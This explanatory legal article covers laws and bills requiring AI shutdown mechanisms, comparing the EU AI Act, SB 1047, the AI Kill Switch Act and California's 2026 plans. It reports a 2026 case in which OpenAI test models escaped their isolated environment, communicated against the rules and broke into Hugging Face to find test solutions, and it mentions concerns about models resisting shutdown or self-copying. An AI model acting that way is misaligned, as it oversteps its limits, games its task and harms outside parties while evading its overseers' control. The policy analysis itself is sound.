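# Requiring Shutdown Mechanisms in AI Systems by Law, and Making Their Absence the Violation

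## What it means to require a shutdown mechanism by law

A shutdown mechanism, which the press calls a kill switch, is any technical means of stopping an AI system or cutting off its access. AI companies that run their own models can usually stop them already because they control the machines, but no US federal law requires them to maintain that ability. Several proposals would require developers to build and maintain a shutdown mechanism. In the strictest version, a developer without one breaks the law even if no one has been harmed and the rest of the design is sound. Similarly, under fire codes, the owner of a building without a fire exit can be fined even if the building has never burned.

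People use "kill switch" for at least three different things, and lawyers have several ways of holding a company responsible when a machine does damage. An invented case helps distinguish them. Larkfield, a developer, rents out an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. A customer gives the agent routine database work. Overnight, without instructions from anyone at Larkfield or the customer's office, the agent breaks into the network of a freight company, Moss, and corrupts its booking records.

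### Capability, trigger and order

If Larkfield's engineers can stop the agent, Larkfield has a shutdown capability. This is a standing ability that includes staff and procedures as well as software, because somebody has to be on duty, know what to turn off and have the authority to do it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to have this capability. The German broadcaster DW explained in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that a company would disable or slow down a number of technical processes, so there is no actual button to press. There is also no single plug to pull, because powerful systems run across many computers at once, as the news site Axios pointed out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

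With an automatic trigger, software detects harmful activity and disables the system without waiting for a human decision. OpenAI has automated the detection but still leaves the shutdown to people. Under the procedure that Axios described, a monitoring system reads the written reasoning that OpenAI's agents produce as they work and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

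The difference could be large for Moss. A trigger might cut the agent off within seconds, even while Larkfield's engineers are asleep. It might also cut off another customer whose agent has permission to test that customer's own defences, because the testing looks just like an attack. A trigger requires a capability, since the software needs some means of stopping the system, but a law could require the capability without the trigger.

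The phrase also covers shutdown orders, which are binding government instructions to a developer to limit or stop a system. The AI Kill Switch Act puts these orders in a separate subsection from the duty to build a shutdown mechanism, with a separate penalty. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without the mechanism would risk a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and a company that defied an order would risk up to $20 million. The company would carry out the order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

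A law can require a shutdown mechanism without letting the government decide when to use it, and the government can cut off access to a hosted model without such a law. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). There was no kill-switch law on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its strongest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export control law, a legal basis that Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered plausible, though he found the facts murky.

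The order was aimed at only some users, but Anthropic suspended the models for everybody because, it told Roll Call and others, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) recorded that the controls were partly eased on 26 June, for a limited set of vetted users, and ended on 30 June. A shutdown order can therefore be only as precise as the shutdown mechanism the developer has already built.

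ControlAI, a group that lobbies for limits on advanced AI, goes further. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, it argues that governments need the means to stop several companies' systems at once, and it raises the possibility of an international switch. With so many versions proposed, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

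### Who can stop what

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Running the model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run inference, and stopping it requires control of the computers it runs on.

Larkfield's agent is a hosted system. The model's weights are stored on servers that Larkfield owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet and receive the model's output. An agent built on such a model works in a loop in which the model proposes a step, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Even if that program runs on the customer's computers, the agent stalls as soon as Larkfield stops running the model.

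Hosting also gives Larkfield choices short of turning everything off. Anadolu's account of the House bill lists the main ones: blocking a suspicious account, reducing a system's computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Larkfield cannot undo steps that the agent has already taken. If the agent has left an ordinary program running inside Moss's network, that program needs no further inference and will keep running until Moss finds it.

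The customer may have its own shutdown mechanism. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has a product called "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. According to Axios, it then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. With a tool like that, Larkfield's customer could have stopped the attack on Moss without calling Larkfield.

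The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down the copies that other people download and run on machines it cannot reach. If Larkfield had released its agent's model this way and a stranger's copy had attacked Moss, Larkfield could have done little more than issue a warning. A switch built into the software would hardly have helped, because a person with a copy can usually remove it. Theft also puts copies beyond the developer's reach. If a hosted model's weights are stolen, the developer can shut down its own copy but not the stolen one. The AI Kill Switch Act accordingly counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a form of loss of control.

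Victims of an attack do not always know which kind of model is behind it, and so whom to contact. When Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and datasets, first reported an intrusion by an AI agent in July 2026, it did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. One proposal would avoid this problem by building the shutdown mechanism into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, which could in principle stop any copy of a model running on them. Axios reported that, according to the think tank, the countries with access to such chips would need to coordinate so that all of the most advanced ones had the feature.

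### Three charges from one attack

Suppose now that Moss wants somebody held responsible. The legal ideas it will meet are older than computers.

Courts distinguish acts from omissions, which are failures to act. In the common-law tradition of the United States and Britain, people generally have no duty to prevent harm they did not cause, so an omission is a legal wrong only where a rule creates a duty to act. For example, parents have a duty to feed their child, but strangers normally do not. A shutdown statute would impose such a duty on developers.

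Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The injured party has to show that the other side owed it reasonable care, failed to provide that care and thereby caused the damage. Strict liability applies even to someone who was careful, so a person who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, however good the cage was. A design defect is a flaw in how a product was planned that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, not a mistake in making one particular item.

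Legislators can also choose between punishing a result, as with causing death by careless driving, and punishing conduct, as with drunk driving, which is an offence even when it causes no harm.

Moss would most naturally complain that Larkfield caused the harm. In negligence, Moss would need to prove that Larkfield was careless, perhaps by testing the agent too little, and that this carelessness led to the corrupted records. Larkfield could reply that its testing was as thorough as anyone's in the industry. Under strict liability that reply would fail, but Moss would still have to prove that Larkfield's agent caused the loss.

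Moss might instead claim that Larkfield designed a dangerous product. Many US courts would then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. (Courts have not settled whether a hosted service is a "product" at all.) Moss could well argue that a better design would have included a shutdown mechanism. But the court would weigh its absence with everything else, and might accept a design without one if the agent had tight limits on what it could access.

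The remaining charge is that Larkfield lacked a shutdown mechanism. A regulator would normally bring it, and Moss would not be a party. The regulator would have to prove that the statute covered Larkfield and that, on a given date, Larkfield could not stop its agent. The attack would be evidence at most. As written, the AI Kill Switch Act does not make carelessness part of the violation, but the developer's culpability and good faith affect the size of the penalty. Such a rule punishes conduct, in this case an omission, and liability is close to strict, although a company has 30 days to correct minor violations and technical defects.

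Different facts would support different charges. If Larkfield has no mechanism and its agent never misbehaves, Larkfield can be charged only with lacking the mechanism. If Larkfield has a working mechanism but nobody notices the attack until morning, the regulator cannot charge it with lacking one, but Moss may have a strong negligence claim. If there is no mechanism and the whole attack takes forty seconds, the regulator wins easily, but Moss will struggle to show that a mechanism would have saved its records. Under negligence per se, the rule in many US states that breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness without further proof, Moss could rely on the regulator's finding, but it would still have to prove causation.

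### The Hugging Face incident

Something close to the invented case happened in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

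Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full strength. The models got out of an environment that was isolated from the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's solutions. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

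The timing matters most for a shutdown law. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much it mattered. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI staff began stopping the test runs only after its monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI later deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it.

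OpenAI seems to have had a shutdown capability all along, but for about eight days it did not know there was anything to shut down. Its situation was closer to the Larkfield example in which everyone sleeps until morning than to the one with no switch. According to Axios, the company now says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), calls the danger "no longer theoretical" and cites both the OpenAI incident and the Anthropic order of June, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The escape is an argument for the part of the bill that would make developers keep control of their systems, and the improvised order is an argument for the part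 that would give the government a proper power to intervene. Lieu's office also cited a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, but did not give the question's wording.

The incident did not give the sponsors the idea. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public. The bill also may not cover the incident, because its definition of a reportable incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the exception lapsed when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as something that happens in a controlled environment. DW wrote that the mechanism would not stop a product in testing.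 But the incident was a public example of AI systems doing serious things for days without their developer's knowledge, and it moved the subject up the agenda in Washington and California.

### From 2017 to December 2026

- 16 February 2017: The European Parliament adopts a resolution on robotics by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, as its summary *Civil law rules on robotics* records. In an annex with the heading "Licence for designers", the European Parliament (2017) tells designers that they "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", so far as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. This is advice and creates no legal duty. At the committee stage, according to FIAMC's *Robots*, members proposed the code of conduct as a voluntary one.
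- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a kill-switch requirement. The veto is the subject of a podcast episode by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. It lifts the controls on 30 June.
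- 16 to 21 July 2026: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, and OpenAI identifies its own models as the source.
- 23 July 2026: Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which becomes H.R. 9917.
- 16 September 2026: Kennedy asks the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objects, and the request fails.
- 18 September 2026: Newsom orders state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how California could require a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, describes the order as a revival of parts of the bill that he had vetoed.
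- December 2026: The federal bills and California's proposals are still pending.

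## What existing laws and current bills require

The European Union has enacted a law requiring a stop control in some AI systems, but the requirement does not apply yet. California's legislature passed a bill with a broader requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and the state is now drafting a replacement. Two bills are pending in Congress. These measures differ on which companies they cover, what those companies must be able to stop, and whether a regulator can fine a company that has no shutdown mechanism but has harmed nobody.

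| | EU AI Act, Article 14 (enacted) | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | AI Kill Switch Act (US House, pending) | California's recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Suppliers of AI for listed high-risk uses | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train; operators of large computing clusters | Companies that offer access to systems built with over $100 million of computing and earned $500 million from them the year before | Developers of large AI systems |
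| What they must be able to stop | The system in use, through a control for the person overseeing it | Training, the model and its derivatives, where the developer controls them | Inference, user access, single accounts or patterns of use, and the whole system | Training, agents and access to models |
| When the duty begins | December 2027 or August 2028 | Before training | When a federal agency's rule takes effect (the rule is due 90 days after enactment) | During training, if legislators follow the report |
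| Automatic trigger | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not in the governor's summary |
| Is absence alone punishable? | Yes | By court order for developers, by fine for cluster operators | Yes, by fine | Depends on the legislation |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations, and only with harm or imminent risk | $2 million a day | Depends on the legislation |
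| Who enforces | National authorities | State attorney general | Department of Homeland Security, with the US attorney general | State regulators, with licensed outside testers |

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

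The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness, managing critical infrastructure, and serving as a safety component in products such as machinery. Article 14 therefore requires the control in a modest hiring tool, but not in a far more powerful general-purpose model unless somebody puts that model to a high-risk use. Larkfield's agent, which does routine database work, would probably not count as high-risk.

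The European and American approaches also differ in who controls the shutdown. Staff at an employer or a bank would press the European button to stop the system they are using, while the American proposals concern the developer's power to stop a model for all its customers at once.

A supplier that leaves the control out can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the authorities do not have to show that anyone was harmed. But the duty is limited to what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier can argue that its particular system did not need the control. Nobody has tested that argument, because the duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were to begin applying in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.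 The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month.

### SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, using average cloud prices at the start of training.

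Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its "derivatives", which included exact copies, modified copies and copies combined with other software. But the definition covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. If Larkfield had published its agent's weights, it would have needed a way to stop the copies on its own servers, but not those on other people's machines.

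Two other rules in the bill would have covered some copies outside the original developer's control. The first applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have become a developer, with a separate duty to be able to shut down the result. The second applied to operators of computing clusters, the very large groups of linked machines that cloud companies rent out. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have needed to be able to shut down any machines that customer was using to train or run models. (A cluster at the bill's minimum size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.) Neither rule would have covered an outsider who ran an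 unmodified copy on a few rented machines.

Shutting down a model can itself cause harm if, for example, a power company depends on it. SB 1047 therefore required developers carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement applied to how developers used the shutdown capability and did not excuse them from having it. The bill also required developers to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. It did not require an automatic trigger, so the decision could be left to people.

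Under the penalty section, California's attorney general could have sued over any violation, but could have obtained a civil penalty from a developer only by showing that the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that is $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones.

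If Larkfield had trained a covered model without any shutdown capability, it would have broken the law even if the model had behaved perfectly. A court could have ordered the company to build the mechanism. Larkfield would have paid no civil penalty unless the attorney general persuaded the court that a powerful model with no off switch is an imminent threat just by existing. That argument looks weak, because if every missing mechanism were an imminent threat, legislators would have had little reason to write that condition for this duty.

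Even after an attack, the penalty would have depended on whether the violation itself caused the harm. If the attack was over in forty seconds, the attorney general would have had the same difficulty proving this as Moss does in a negligence case.

Cluster operators had no such protection. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 for a first violation, a trivial sum for a large cloud company, and up to $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. These penalties did not require any harm to have occurred. SB 1047 therefore did contain a fine for lacking a shutdown capability, but it fell on the company that owned the computers.

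Both chambers had passed the final text by 29 August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it in September. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, he objected mainly that the bill covered all large models regardless of risk, when it should have focused on high-risk models of every size. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Independent, adds that he sided with technology companies that found the requirements too rigid and feared they would hurt innovation. As reported, both objections were to the whole bill rather than to shutdown mechanisms in particular, which left Newsom some room to return to the idea. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but omits the kill switch.

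### The AI Kill Switch Act

As introduced in the US House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act would bind companies only through a rule issued by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue it, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects computer networks. That deadline is ambitious because federal agencies normally publish a draft rule and consider comments on it, which often takes a year or more. If the agency ran late, companies would have no requirement to follow in the meantime.

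The rule would have to make each covered company maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define the difference between stopping inference and shutting a system down, which sound much the same. Its requirement to suspend selected access is more demanding. A company that could only shut off its model for everyone at once would be in violation. Anthropic's trouble with the June export order shows that selective suspension can be hard even for a leading developer. But the bill refers to accounts, users and patterns of use that somebody has already identified, so it would not obviously have required Anthropic to find out which users were foreign.

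The list does not include speed. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the proposal as ensuring that systems can be "immediately powered off", but the duty to maintain the capability has no time limit. SB 1047 did include the word "promptly". Under the text of the federal bill, a developer that needed three days to stop its model could argue that it complied. The bill requires a "technical capability" but does not mention having anyone on duty to use it, and the list does not cover halting a training run. The agency could address some of these gaps in its rule. The bill requires it to consider a graduated framework, with milder measures such as slowing a system down, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but leaves the agency to decide what to do about either.

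The agency would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, but not until 180 days after enactment. Even if everyone met the deadlines, companies could be under a binding duty for three months before those standards came out.

#### Which companies it would cover

The bill applies only to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at prevailing US cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or something that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

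The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue. Suppose Larkfield earns $450 million from its agent in 2027 and $900 million in 2028. The bill would first cover it in January 2029, however capable the agent had become by then. The bill would not cover a well-funded laboratory that trains a powerful model but sells nothing. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would have covered both developers before training.

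Falling prices could also take a system out of the bill's scope. SB 1047 valued computing at its price when training began. The federal bill uses the prevailing price, as determined by the Secretary, but does not specify a date. If cloud prices halved, the agency might value a system that took $150 million of computing at only $75 million. The words "operates a system that incorporates such technology" could also cover a large company whose product runs on someone else's model. Such a company can stop sending requests to the model but cannot shut it down for anyone else, and it is unclear whether the bill would require it to.

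These numbers could change, because the Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, taking account of national security, the burden on small businesses and how developers make model weights available. The agency could use the last factor to address open-weight models, but the text does not specify how a developer would maintain a capability to stop copies it cannot reach.

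#### What a missing mechanism could cost

Assume now that Larkfield is well above both thresholds and that the agency's rule takes effect on 1 March. Larkfield has no way of stopping its agent, and it finishes building one 100 days later. The agent does its work throughout and harms nobody. The Secretary may impose up to $2 million for each day of violation, so the most that Larkfield could owe is:

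100 days × $2 million a day = $200 million

For a company with exactly $500 million in annual AI revenue, this would be 40% of that revenue. Under SB 1047, Larkfield would have faced a lawsuit and perhaps a court order for the same 100 harmless days.

The $200 million is a maximum, and the bill sets no minimum. The Secretary would have to give notice and offer a hearing, then weigh the seriousness and length of the violation, Larkfield's culpability and good faith, any past violations, and whether it had reported itself. A company that was late because of a supplier's failure might pay very little. The Secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court over a violation that was about to happen.

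The cure clause could eliminate the penalty for a broken shutdown mechanism. Suppose a software update disabled Larkfield's working mechanism on 1 March, and engineers noticed the fault 70 days later and repaired it 20 days after that. Larkfield would have gone 90 days without a shutdown mechanism, but the law would not treat this as a violation because the company corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the repair had taken 40 days, the clause would not have applied, and the maximum penalty would have been $220 million (110 days at $2 million per day).

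The clause also covers "de minimis" violations, meaning trivial ones. A company that never built a mechanism would struggle to use either half of the clause, because it has no mechanism that could be defective, and lacking one is hardly trivial under a law that requires it. The word "discovery" is a weaker spot, because the 30 days run from discovery and the bill does not specify whose discovery counts. On one reading, the period never starts for a company that never tests its switch, so a fault could last a year and still be curable. The Secretary would presumably treat deliberate ignorance harshly when setting a penalty, but can set one only if there is a violation.

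The bill also does not require companies to test the mechanism or prove that it works. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony and open an investigation, but the bill provides for audits only after a shutdown order. A separate proposal might fill part of this gap. On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors the Commerce Department would accredit, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

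#### Whether it would have applied to the Hugging Face breach

The main obstacle is the bill's exclusion for structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that an event identical to the Hugging Face breach would not appear to trigger the government's emergency powers. The counter-argument, that the exclusion stopped applying when the models escaped the test environment, relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and OpenAI could argue that a scored test is still a structured test after the model escapes.

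Even without the exclusion, the breach would have had to fit one of the bill's categories. The thresholds for unintended harm are ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The breach fell far short of the first, and no public account puts the damage as high as the second. The government would therefore have had to call it a loss of control, meaning that the models were pursuing a goal OpenAI had not intended. That seems right for breaking into another company, although OpenAI might have answered that the models were looking for the test's solutions, and that it had told them to solve the test.

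The duty to build a shutdown mechanism is separate from these rules on incident reports and emergency orders, and it has no exception for testing. If OpenAI qualified as a covered company through its commercial products, the bill can be read as requiring it to be able to stop every system above the $100 million threshold, including the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. A narrower reading could exclude that model, because the definition of a covered company repeatedly refers to "such technology", meaning technology that the company offers to third parties and earns money from, and OpenAI never meant to offer the model to anyone. The question would not have arisen under SB 1047, because its duty began before training and did not depend on a release.

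On either reading, OpenAI would probably not have been in violation, because it stopped the models once it knew what they were doing. So the breach the sponsors cited in support of their bill might not have led to a fine, a compulsory report or an emergency order under it. If legislators want the law to cover such a case, the simplest change would be to end the testing exclusion as soon as a system acts on computers outside the test.

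#### Its prospects

The bill went to committee after its introduction. In August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass it this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce it.

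### Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

Kennedy told his colleagues that under the Senate proposal, anyone who is "going to sell an advanced AI model" in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, according to A News. AI labs would have to develop and deploy their own mechanisms for slowing or halting their agents, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*.

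Kennedy's summary specifies that the company would hold the switch, but not what makes a model advanced, how quickly the switch must work or what a company without one would pay. Taken literally, it would not cover a developer that gives its model away, since a free download is not a sale. A small company selling a single powerful model would be covered from its first customer, whereas the House bill would cover it only once it had earned $500 million.

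Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if one senator objects. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, he was unsure whether anyone would object. He thought his idea was the only one the Senate could manage soon, and that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed his bill with competing proposals from both sides of the chamber, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance.

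On 16 September Rand Paul objected, mainly because he thought the mandate too open-ended, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the subject. Kennedy rejected this as another delay. The objection blocked only the shortcut, so Kennedy could still take the bill through committee and a normal vote, though he too has only until the end of this Congress.

Paul asked whether the mandate would cover ordinary medical software, which is unclear because the mandate sets no thresholds. The House bill addresses this problem with its $100 million and $500 million thresholds, but they exclude new companies and unsold models.

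### California's second attempt

Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom returned to the kill switch in an order that bound state agencies but not developers. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

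The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, the deadline Newsom had set. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on legal and regulatory design for AI. It recommends that developers of large AI systems "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies", in the words of CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the same duty as developing "verified risk-containment protocols".

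California's plan would require a company to demonstrate that it has a shutdown capability, whereas under the federal bill the Secretary would have to discover that a company lacked one and establish this at a hearing. In California, a developer that could not or would not demonstrate the capability would presumably be in breach without further proof, long before any accident. The state would rely on licensed outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, to do the testing.

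The protocols would cover more than switching off a model for customers. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers and include procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent testers would periodically check that an advanced model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. SB 1047 also covered training and cloud providers, but its annual audits were for compliance in general, and it did not specifically require anyone to test whether a model would resist shutdown.

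According to the same account, the report also acknowledges that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent outside servers, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. Developers would be the first ones responsible for containing a failure, and the state could order a shutdown if they could not or would not contain it.

The recommendations are not binding without legislation, and California currently has no power to order the kind of immediate shutdown they describe, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. Fines and the exact size at which a developer comes under the duty will depend on what the legislature passes. The legislature has some freedom to decide these because the federal bill, as introduced, contains no general clause overriding state AI laws.

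Meanwhile, the state is using existing law. In the week of the report's release, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. According to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), the suit alleges that hundreds of agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. The suit concerns harm already done and does not need a statute on shutdown mechanisms.

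California Governor Newsom, who leaves office in January, announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He told journalists that his successor would also get the legislation passed, but five or six months later.

By 1 December, Newsom's plan had changed a little. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed. Such an order can prepare offices and procedures, but the bills would still have to create the duty on developers and any penalty for breaking it.

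The new legislature takes its seats on 7 December. Newsom would like a special session, which would bring a law into force much sooner than the ordinary calendar, when most bills passed in 2027 take effect on 1 January 2028. CalMatters thinks the decision will more likely fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", a phrase that fits the state's power to order a shutdown better than a developer's duty to be able to carry one out. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will not be in the legislature to argue for that distinction because he has won a seat in Congress, where he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation.

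## The case for making the missing mechanism the violation

Supporters of the House bill mostly cite the dangers of AI. In the July press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, complains that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a reason to want shutdown mechanisms, but it does not explain why the law should punish a developer for lacking one rather than wait and punish the harm. The best argument for punishing the absence is that a regulator can show that a mechanism is missing far more easily than anyone can show who caused a disaster, and a company too small to pay for the disaster can still pay a fine.

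### What each charge requires

The three charges that Larkfield could face after the attack on Moss require different evidence.

| What the accuser must prove | Harm caused (negligence) | Defective design | Missing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody suffered harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer's carelessness or the product's defect caused it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer could have foreseen that kind of harm | Yes | Usually | No |
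| The developer was careless | Yes | Not separately | No |
| A safer design was available at an acceptable cost | Sometimes | Yes, in many states | No |
| The statute covers this developer and system | No | No | Yes |
| On a given date, the developer could not stop the system | Only if that was the carelessness | Only if that was the defect | Yes |

Nobody at Larkfield predicted that an agent doing database work would attack a freight company, and its lawyers would probably start by arguing that nobody reasonably could have. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) finds that foreseeability is a condition of every type of legal liability. Even strict liability offences depend on it indirectly, because legislators create them only if they foresee that the conduct may cause harm. Under a shutdown statute, therefore, the legislature decides whether the harm is foreseeable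 once for all developers, instead of leaving the question to the courts. Since July 2026, legislators can hardly say that they couldn't foresee an agent breaking into another company.

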